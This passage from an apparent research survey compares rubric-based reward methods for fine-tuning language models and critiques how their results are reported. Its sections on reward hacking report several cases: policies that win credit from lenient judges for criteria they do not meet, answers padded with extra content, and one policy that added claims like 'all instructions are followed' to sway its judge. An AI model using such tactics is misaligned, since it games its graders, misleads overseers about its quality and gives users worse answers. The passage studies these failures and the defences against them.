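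Another method, *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026), infers criteria from the comments that human reviewers attach to passages in a document. One model uses the current rubric to predict the comment on each passage and records which criteria it applied. A second model compares the prediction with the reviewer's comment, and a third revises the rubric where they disagree. For example, if the rubric leads the first model to criticize a proposal's grammar when the reviewer objected to a missing control group, the third model can add a criterion or narrow the one that caused the mistake.

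Mismatched comments give the refinement step much more specific information than RRD's pass counts, because they show what the rubric overlooked and not just that a criterion fails to separate responses. The method also produces one reusable rubric for each type of document, so its cost doesn't grow with every new prompt.

Yoshida and colleagues tested it on nine tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro predicting the comments and rating how well each prediction matched the original on a scale from 0 to 10:

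| Rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.90 |
| Initial rubric, inferred from comments | 4.66 |
| After refinement | 4.78 |
| After refinement that links each mistake to the criteria used | 4.93 |

The initial rubric accounts for 1.76 of the 2.03 points gained, or 87%. RRD shows a similar pattern with GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where most of the improvement came from giving the proposer useful material before the loop began. Refinement also helped less on the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, raising the score from 3.21 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 8.54 to 8.71 for essays. In the other seven tasks, a language model wrote the documents and the comments came from existing rubrics, so the underlying criteria are easier to recover than a real reviewer's unstated standards.

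## Does refinement give a better and more stable training reward?

A judge of response pairs often compares answers from two different models. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the rubric is used to rank eight answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these tend to share strengths and faults. All eight therefore get the same score on many criteria, and those criteria have no effect on training. Splitting them is supposed to produce criteria on which the answers' scores differ.

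### What a split changes in the update

The quantity that drives the update for answer $i$, its reward minus the group's average, is also a sum over criteria:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,(g_{ik}-p_k)$$

Here $g_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ passes criterion $k$ and 0 if it fails, and $p_k$ is the share of the group that passes. A criterion that all eight answers pass contributes zero, whatever its weight. If seven answers pass, each gains 0.125 times the criterion's weight and the eighth loses 0.875 times that weight.

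Suppose all eight drafts of the sales email pass "Includes a concrete benefit tied to money", and this is the only criterion. The proposer replaces it with "Says that faster pages bring in more sales" and "Estimates the increase in sales". The reward is the fraction of criteria that a draft passes:

| Number of drafts | Says faster pages bring more sales | Estimates the increase | Reward before split | $A_i$ before | Reward after split | $A_i$ after |
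|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last two drafts promise a different benefit, such as lower advertising costs. Before the split, the policy learns nothing from this prompt. After the split, training makes the first two drafts more probable and the last two less probable. The average reward also falls from 1 to 0.5, although the drafts are the same. If the old criterion stays in the rubric, the average falls to 0.67 and the updates shrink to ±0.33.

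Criteria on which every answer gets the same verdict can also shrink the score differences produced by the other criteria. If the program divides the score by the total weight and six of ten equally weighted criteria don't separate the answers, no two scores can differ by more than 0.4. GRPO corrects for this by dividing by the standard deviation. RRD trains with Dr.GRPO, which skips that step, so a prompt with many such criteria has less influence on the policy.

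The problem is common. *RuACT* (2026), a paper on a training method from Zhejiang University and Huawei, tracked 122,768 cases of a criterion applied to a group of eight answers while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. All eight answers passed in 35.7% of cases and all eight failed in 25.2%, so the criterion had an effect in only about two cases in five. When a separate judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on single criteria, its scores varied for 71% of the criteria that all eight answers had passed. This supports the idea that a coarse criterion often hides differences in quality, though some of the variation could come from inconsistency in the judge's scoring.

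### Splitting before training or during it

RRD finishes its rubrics before training starts and splits criteria based on the sampled responses, not the policy's own answers. If strong models wrote those responses, as in the judging tests, the loop may produce criteria that a small policy almost never meets and that start to matter only as the policy improves. When the policy has a 10% chance of passing a criterion, all eight answers fail it in 43% of groups. At 5%, they all fail in 66% of groups.

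Strictness could be an advantage later in training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes how a fixed rubric stops distinguishing between answers once the policy has learned to meet it. A strict rubric should take longer to reach this point.

Some evidence suggests that changing the rubric during training works better than fixing it in advance. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria as the policy learns, which raised a HealthBench-Hard score from 8.83 to 13.02. Retraining from scratch with only the final rubric raised the score to 9.04, which is 5% of that gain. On a second benchmark, the final rubric alone recovered 21% of the gain. These rubrics didn't come from RRD, but the result suggests that even a well-revised rubric can be much less effective when training uses all of it from the start.

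### The reward curves

Shen and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, on 4,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. They removed toxic prompts and duplicates. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, GPT-OSS-120B judged eight answers per prompt against them, and training ran for up to 1,000 steps. For comparison, they also trained policies with rewards from one-pass rubrics, Chasing the Tail, and a judge's direct preferences.

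With RRD and whitened-uniform weights, the reward rose by 150 to 160% for Qwen3-4B and by 55 to 60% for Llama3.1-8B. With one-pass rubrics and Chasing the Tail, it rose by only 10 to 20%. Shen and colleagues take the larger increase as evidence that RRD gives a much stronger learning signal.

But the curves show the reward during training, which each method calculates with its own rubric. Shen and colleagues don't describe any common rubric for scoring all the policies. Percentage gains on different rubrics aren't comparable, because a strict rubric gives lower scores at the start and leaves more room to improve. For example:

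| Hypothetical rubric | Starting reward | Final reward | Increase | Share of missing reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.25 | 0.65 | 160% | 53% |
| Lenient | 0.75 | 0.86 | 15% | 44% |

Two policies could improve by similar amounts and still produce curves as far apart as those in the paper, because the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting reward. On a scale that ends at 1, a reward can rise by 160% only if it starts at 0.385 or below. RRD tends to produce low starting rewards because it keeps splitting criteria that more than a quarter of the sampled responses pass. Whitened-uniform weights can also bring the starting total closer to zero, since some of them can be negative.

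*RuACT* includes similar curves for methods with and without split criteria and warns that their reward levels aren't comparable. A fair comparison would score every policy's answers with the same independent rubric.

### Two outside tests

Shen and colleagues tested the finished policies on two benchmarks that supply their own criteria. One of them, BiGGen Bench, has open-ended tasks, each with criteria written for it. The reported scores cover instruction following, grounding in supplied material, refinement, planning, reasoning about other people's beliefs, general reasoning, tool use and safety. The tasks resemble the WildChat prompts, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the policy improved at the kind of work it was trained on.

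HealthBench tests how well the training carries over to medicine. Its developers worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench-Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) shows part of a rubric for a user who has mild ear pain and some ear drops from the pharmacy. The response gains points for explaining possible causes, such as an infection or earwax, and loses points for recommending the drops without asking what they are.

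These are the overall scores, in percent:

| Reward used in training | BiGGen, Qwen | BiGGen, Llama | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | HealthBench-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Judge's preference, no rubric | 78.5 | 66.3 | 57.0 | 44.1 |
| One-pass rubric, with sampled responses | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| Chasing the Tail | 78.6 | 67.3 | 58.7 | 47.5 |
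| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| RRD, weights assigned by a model | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| RRD, whitened-uniform weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

RRD again has the best score in every column, but its lead is much smaller than the reward curves suggest. Dividing the improvement into steps shows where it came from, in percentage points:

| Step | BiGGen, Qwen | BiGGen, Llama | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | HealthBench-Hard, Llama |
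|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with a one-pass rubric | +1.3 | −0.1 | +3.4 | +10.1 |
| Refine it with the loop, equal weights | +2.1 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Switch to whitened-uniform weights | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Total | +4.9 | +4.1 | +5.8 | +12.2 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the one-pass rubric accounts for 59% of Qwen's gain and 83% of Llama's. Llama gained 7.0 points even without a rubric. The loop matters more on BiGGen Bench, where one-pass rubrics barely improved either policy.

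Of the eight categories in BiGGen Bench, safety shows the largest gap between one-pass rubrics and RRD with whitened-uniform weights, for both policies. Training with one-pass rubrics lowered the safety score from 75.9 to 71.1 for Qwen and from 70.1 to 61.0 for Llama, while RRD raised it to 79.5 and 70.9. RRD with equal weights gave nearly the same safety scores. The safety gain may be the loop's most useful effect in training, but it is hard to explain because Shen and colleagues had removed toxic prompts from the training data.

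### Could another training run change the order?

Shen and colleagues report one score for each policy, without repeated training runs or margins of error. Some of the detailed results look erratic. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen's instruction-following score was 49.5 with equal weights, 50.7 with model-assigned weights and 64.3 with whitened-uniform weights. Llama's scores for the same three rewards were 36.3, 42.2 and 41.8, so Qwen's 14-point jump with whitened-uniform weights didn't recur.

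Other studies show how much results can vary between repeated runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with two ways of combining criteria, using three random seeds for each. On HealthBench, the better reward led by 5.2, 1.9 and 1.3 points across the three seeds. RRD's lead over a one-pass rubric on HealthBench-Hard was 2.4 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama, which is within that range. Variation was smaller in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), which found a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across three seeds on its main medical test, although its HealthBench results varied more.

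All three versions of RRD beat the one-pass rubric in all four columns, and this consistency is evidence in RRD's favour. But these 12 comparisons use only two one-pass policies, one for each base model. If training happened to go badly for either of them, every version of RRD would look better against it.

The number of test conversations also limits precision. Bablani and colleagues report standard errors of up to 0.8 points on 2,500 HealthBench conversations, which would be about 1.3 points on 1,000. Testing policies on the same conversations gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but the loop's gains of 0.8 and 0.4 points with equal weights are still too small to rely on.

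### HealthBench-Hard scores on an unusual scale

Scores for untrained models ought to be similar across studies, but Shen and colleagues' scores are far higher than others:

| Untrained model | Conversations | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 37.1% | Shen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,500 from HealthBench | 14.1% | Bablani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 55.9% | Shen and colleagues |
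| Qwen3-4B | 500 from HealthBench | 32.8% or 35.5%, depending on the judge | *RuACT* |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | 26.6% or 38.1%, depending on the judge | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |

The hard subset should give lower scores. Bablani and colleagues found that almost every method they tried on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored zero on it under the official rules. The average can be negative under those rules, and the benchmark reports a negative average as zero.

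One possible explanation is the treatment of penalties. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the official score as the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, including negative ones, divided by the total of the positive points alone. If a rubric has 50 positive points and a response earns 30 of them but incurs 25 penalty points, its official score is 10%. A program that ignored the penalties would give it 60%. Shen and colleagues define their score as points awarded divided by points possible, which doesn't specify how they handled penalties.

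A lenient grader could also raise the scores. Shen and colleagues name GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training, but they don't name the model that graded the outside tests. The choice of grader affects the size of a gain as well as the starting score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score by 17.7 points when graded by a model from the same family as the training judge, but by only 5.5 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If GPT-OSS-120B also graded Shen and colleagues' outside tests, some of the improvement might not appear under a different judge.

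None of this necessarily changes how the policies rank, since Shen and colleagues presumably graded them all the same way. It does mean that a 12-point gain in their table has no clear equivalent in other studies. When Bablani and colleagues trained the same type of Llama model with physician-written criteria as the reward, its HealthBench score fell from 14.1% to 11.6%. They used different training prompts and ran each configuration once, but their result makes Llama's 10.1-point gain from a one-pass rubric look unusual.

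### Four meanings of "stable"

Shen and colleagues call RRD's reward more stable, meaning that its curve rises smoothly and keeps rising while the baselines level off early. Smoothness depends partly on how many criteria the rubric has. If criteria vary independently, an average over 20 of them fluctuates about 40% less than an average over seven, even if the extra criteria have nothing to do with quality. But expressing the reward as a percentage of a low starting value magnifies its fluctuations, which makes a smooth curve harder to achieve.

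Stability can also mean that training doesn't break down. *RubricRM* (2026) trains a model to judge images. When the researchers kept groups whose answers all had the same reward, the average reward collapsed late in training and responses became much longer. Filtering out those groups prevented this. RRD could plausibly have a similar benefit by making such groups less common, but Shen and colleagues don't report a collapse in any of their baselines.

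For someone choosing a training method, the most important sense of "stable" may be that repeated runs produce similar policies, which a smooth curve from one run can't establish.

Finally, a verdict is stable if the judge would repeat it. *RAR^2* leaves out criteria with unstable verdicts, which helped more on HealthBench than on a second benchmark where such criteria were rarer. But repeatable verdicts aren't always accurate. When the researchers made the judge choose its most probable output each time, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

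### Later evidence from splitting the policy's own criteria

Sun and colleagues reproduced RRD as a judge but didn't train a policy with it. The closest later training test is in *RuACT*, which splits a criterion when all eight of the policy's current answers pass it. A language model proposes up to five narrower criteria, and the program keeps at most three that distinguish between those answers.

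The old criterion keeps half of its weight, and the new ones share the other half. In the earlier sales email example, the three groups of drafts would get rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. This keeps a subject from gaining importance just because the model divided it into several criteria, which can happen in RRD with equal weights.

To test whether the new criteria improve the reward, the researchers compared its rankings with a separate judge's view of quality on 300 new groups of answers. A tie in the reward counted as half correct:

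| Reward | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With narrower criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled narrower criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs but agreed least with the judge, so separation alone is a poor goal. The properly matched criteria did better because they broke ties. Splitting made the reward more informative by letting it rank more pairs, while its accuracy on the pairs it separated stayed at about 62%, after adjusting for the half credit given to ties.

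The effect on the trained policies was modest. These are average scores on four medical and scientific benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, GRPO | 45.0% | 56.5% |
| Original criteria, reweighted by how well they separate answers | 45.3% | 57.3% |
| Splitting only | 47.0% | 57.3% |
| Splitting, plus guidance on criteria that all answers fail | 47.2% | 59.1% |

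Splitting criteria gained 1.9 points for the smaller policy and 0.8 points for the larger one. For the larger policy, changing the weights of the existing criteria gained nearly the same amount. Each result comes from a single seed, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

Of the 93,523 proposed criteria, 64% were of no use because they gave all eight answers the same verdict, and the program kept only 21%. RRD checks its narrower criteria against the sampled responses, which does not show how many of them would give all the policy's answers the same verdict.

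The last row of the table covers criteria that all eight answers fail, which RRD leaves alone. When the researchers added each of 100 such criteria to the prompt, the share of answers that met it rose from 1.1% to 91.3%. The untrained policy could usually meet these criteria but rarely did unless told to. *RuACT* therefore shows the criterion to a copy of the policy and uses that copy to guide the original, which doesn't see it. For Qwen3-4B, adding this guidance to splitting gained another 1.8 points, more than twice the gain from splitting alone.

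A reward can work even when it separates answers far less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested the opposite of splitting by rewriting each medical checklist as a single criterion that a response had to meet in full. In 63 to 66% of groups, all responses then received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal. Yet the policies averaged 33.5% on HealthBench over three seeds, compared with 32.1% for policies trained on a weighted sum of the separate criteria.

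## Does meeting the criteria make answers better?

Shen and colleagues tested their trained policies on two benchmarks that both score answers against written criteria. Training rewards anything that makes the judge mark a criterion as met, so a policy can score higher on such tests while its answers get worse, a problem known as reward hacking.

Sometimes the judge passes an answer that doesn't meet a criterion. For example, a criterion might require the answer to ask where a patient lives, but the judge passes an answer that only mentions that guidelines vary by region. In other cases, the judge makes no mistakes but the rubric omits something important. If no criterion covers false claims, an answer full of them can still get the maximum reward.

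Splitting can prevent some of the judge's errors because it gives the judge smaller questions. It fixes an omission only if the proposer happens to write the missing criterion.

### When the judge passes answers it should fail

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured both problems on medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the policy had newly started to pass, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check them. This is the share of the new credit that all three rejected:

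| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Late in training, the weaker judge gave most of its new credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Shen and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, so their policies probably had fewer chances to exploit it.

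The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong passes by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge assumed something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4%, it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the specific claim.

Splitting could help most with the 36.0% of errors in which the judge passes a whole criterion because the answer meets part of it. It would turn the criterion about George Washington and his two terms into two questions, which the judge would answer separately. A lenient judge also makes RRD more likely to split such criteria, because half-correct answers raise their pass counts. The other errors would probably remain, since a narrower criterion doesn't make the judge read the answer more carefully.

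*MetaRubric* found that judges often still pass an answer after it loses the content that met the criterion. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion but leave general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the two judges still passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

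A policy can also learn to persuade the judge directly. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on instruction following, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. For every prompt, the researchers added two criteria that made the judge look for such tricks, and they report that this solved the problem.

### When the rubric leaves something out

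A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the three strong models also compared the untrained model to the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the total weight, and those that reward it for avoiding a fault had only 8.6%. During training, the policy's pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the content criteria but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the fault criteria. These changes are consistent with what the weights reward, though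 this is only a correlation. RRD's final rubric for the sales email favors content just as heavily.

Adding up separate verdicts also lets a policy make up for a serious failure with several easy successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Training with a weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

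The researchers could see this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher by naming one more item, even if it dropped the main recommendation.

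Shortening the answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged, so length alone didn't explain the damage. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, undid a third of the damage.

Splitting criteria can make it easier for an answer to make up for missing an important one. If "tells the user to call an ambulance" is one of seven equally weighted criteria, an answer that misses it loses 14% of the reward. If the loop splits the other six until the rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, the answer loses only 5%, and meeting any one of the other 19 can make up for it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes expert-written rubrics for training, warns that splitting criteria as far as possible weakens the reward and recommends stopping at the smallest meaningful unit.

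The harm varies by subject. Two judges given no rubric preferred the policy trained on the weighted sum to the untrained model almost always in writing and usually in dialogue. RRD's training prompts came from general conversations, so the medical results may overstate the risk of using RRD.

### Editing answers to pass or fail a rubric

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026) tests whether improving an answer on a model-written rubric also improves it on an expert's. Instead of training a policy, the researchers edited existing answers:

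1. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes.
2. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a rubric for every question without seeing any answers.
3. GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answer as little as possible to pass every criterion in a rubric. It also made a version that failed every criterion.
4. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the edited answers on the physicians' rubric, with three verdicts per criterion and a majority vote.

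The researchers also did the reverse, editing answers to suit the physicians' rubric and scoring them on the generated ones. For edits meant to pass a rubric, the measure is

$$Q = \frac{\text{criteria passed after the edit} - \text{criteria passed before}}{\text{criteria failed before}}$$

where all three counts are for the other rubric. If an answer first meets 10 of 16 expert criteria and then meets 11, $Q$ is 1/6, or 17%. For edits meant to fail a rubric, $Q$ is the net share of previously passed criteria that the answer loses.

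| The edited answer | Scored on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Loses 55–70% of the criteria it had met |
| Fails every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Loses 40–65% of the criteria it had met |
| Passes every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Gains 11% of the unmet criteria with Opus 5's rubrics; no significant gain with the others |
| Passes every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Significant gain only on Qwen's rubrics |

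The generated rubrics could be used to detect a badly damaged answer, but making a good answer meet all their criteria barely improved it. Training depends on criteria that improve good answers. Standard comparisons between generated and expert rubrics gave middling values for all three models and didn't show that the rubrics were better at detecting damage than at improving answers.

The size of the edits explains part of this result. Answers edited to fail every generated criterion averaged 42% of their original length, and almost any cut that large would lose some expert criteria. The loss of 55 to 70% therefore probably exaggerates how closely the generated rubrics match the physicians' rubrics. The small gains are harder to explain this way, because answers edited to pass every generated criterion became 46% longer on average. Some of the added text may have been useful in ways that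 the physicians' rubrics don't cover. The pattern was similar for answers from most other models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

The researchers then edited answers to change the result on one generated criterion at a time. When the original answer failed a criterion, editing it to pass had no effect on any expert criterion in 82 to 87% of cases. When the original answer passed, editing it to fail had no effect in 47 to 57% of cases.

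Even the experts' rubrics had redundant criteria. Making an answer fail one expert criterion also made it fail at least one other in 53% of cases, and making it pass one led it to pass another in 29%.

These were one-pass rubrics, not refined with RRD or any other method. The result is still a concern for RRD, whose loop is designed to add criteria that most answers fail. Suppose an answer fails 15 of the 20 criteria in a refined rubric. At the rates in this study, only two or three of those 15 would, if met, improve the answer on any expert criterion.

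RRD may do better than that, because it gives its proposer sampled responses and filters out some bad criteria. A small policy is also more likely than GPT-5.6-Terra to fail basic requirements that experts care about. But no step in RRD checks whether a demanding criterion matters to the user.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

One remedy is to penalize unnecessary text. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary rubric rewards as measuring only coverage, which is how much of the required content an answer includes. Its reward, FORK, adds a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

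To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge first matches them to criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit, divided equally among the sentences that help to meet it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. With coverage $C$ and precision $P$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

where a $\beta$ above 1 gives coverage more weight.

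Suppose a sales email has five accurate sentences and its rubric has three criteria: audience, financial benefit and call to action. The first sentence addresses the right audience and promises higher sales, the next two repeat the promise, the fourth asks for a reply, and the fifth gives the agency's history. Their credits are 1.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the first and fourth sentences count as necessary, so precision is 0.4. Coverage is 1, and with $\beta = 1$ the reward is 0.57. Deleting the other three sentences raises the reward to 1, whereas a reward based on coverage alone would be 1 for both versions.

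Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the answers:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
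| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, probably because two criteria have little effect on the score in a long rubric and because a long answer almost always fails them.

Using the judge's overall preference worked nearly as well as FORK, so much of the improvement came from no longer optimizing for coverage alone. But FORK kept more of the coverage. With $\beta = 1.25$, its coverage was 35.8%, the same as with the ordinary reward, and its precision was 49.0%.

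Coverage alone may have done less damage than the 3.1% suggests. An answer of 9,195 characters is close to the 2,000-token training limit. If the tests used the same limit, some answers would have lost because they were cut off. On science questions, where answers grew much less, the policy trained with the ordinary reward won 38.6% of comparisons and FORK's won 61.5%.

FORK also inherits the rubric's omissions, because it treats a sentence as unnecessary if it doesn't help to meet a criterion. Including an important warning would therefore lower the reward if the rubric didn't mention it. RRD's loop could make the necessity check more accurate by adding criteria that cover more of the real requirements, but if it added a criterion that rewards an unwanted case study, FORK would count the case study as necessary.

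### Attacking the rubric before training

RRD's proposer studies ordinary answers from strong models, which aren't written to exploit the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for bad answers that get full marks. In each round of its method, RubricArmor, one model tries to write a seriously flawed answer that passes every criterion. If the answer passes them all and another model confirms the flaw, a third model repairs the rubric. The repair is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

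For example, an answer may correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives the answer full marks, so the repair adds a check for the false statement.

The researchers also tested RRD with equal weights. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics, GPT-4.1 mini judged all the answers, and ties counted as half correct. These are the percentages of pairs judged correctly:

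| Test | One-pass rubric | RRD | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 53.7 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 70.6 | 77.8 | 83.3 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 69.2 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 64.4 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 77.6 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| RM-Bench, code | 69.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 89.9 | 80.9 | 91.6 |
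| RewardBench, difficult chat | 74.7 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.1 | 77.1 |

RRD did better than one-pass rubrics on five tests and worse on four, including by 9 points on safety. Its largest gains were on questions with a correct answer, which fits the earlier suspicion that sampled responses supply solutions. In Sun and colleagues' reproduction, by contrast, RRD helped mainly on chat. The comparison here is fairer in one respect, because the judge applied every rubric the same way.

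RubricArmor's average number of criteria on JudgeBench rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so its gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Two versions with parts of the method removed scored close to RRD's average of 72.1% across the nine tests. The version in which a model only described possible faults, without writing a bad answer, averaged 71.7%. The version in which it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate fault averaged 72.8%. The full method's lead therefore seems to depend on having concrete answers with confirmed faults.

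The gain also depends on which model writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, the gain was 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.2 with GPT-4.1 and 0.9 with GLM-5.1. In training, RubricArmor led on 13 of 15 measures across three policies, but often by a small margin. Qwen3-4B scored 78.7 on BiGGen Bench after training with RubricArmor, compared with 77.3 after training with one-pass rubrics and 76.5 before training. The researchers didn't train a policy with RRD's rubrics.

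A confirmed fault is only as reliable as the model that confirms it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) attacks generated rubrics using tasks with no valid solution, where an honest answer has to say so. On 45 selected tasks, attackers succeeded at least 36% of the time against every rubric generator, but never against rubrics that followed a list of permitted and prohibited claims. However, the success rate for one fixed set of rubrics and answers ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending on how success was checked.

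### Revising the rubric while the policy learns

A rubric that resists every attack before training can still stop being useful later. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, late in one training run, all eight answers got full credit from the rubric in 41.2% of groups, so it could no longer rank the answers in those groups.

OnlineRubrics, introduced in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), adds criteria at every training step. A model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Another step removes duplicates, leaving about eight criteria.

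In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mention limewater turning milky. One answer also claims that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Both get full marks until a comparison produces a criterion that separates them.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a limit on the error from missing criteria. If $g_U$ is the training update that a complete rubric would give and $g_R$ is the one from the current rubric, then

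$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The last term is the total weight of the missing criteria, and the square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a criterion lowers the limit, but only if it belongs in the complete rubric and has the right weight. The formula doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad criterion.

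They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared its answers with those of a reference model on two benchmarks of general instructions:

| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
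| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

New criteria helped on every measure, but correcting for length removed all of the fixed rubric's AlpacaEval gain and most of the gain from OnlineRubrics. In Ryu and colleagues' medical tests, OnlineRubrics reached the highest coverage of any method (38.7%), yet its answers averaged 8,736 characters and won only 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. OnlineRubrics can add criteria against padding, but its reward is still a sum that additional content usually increases.

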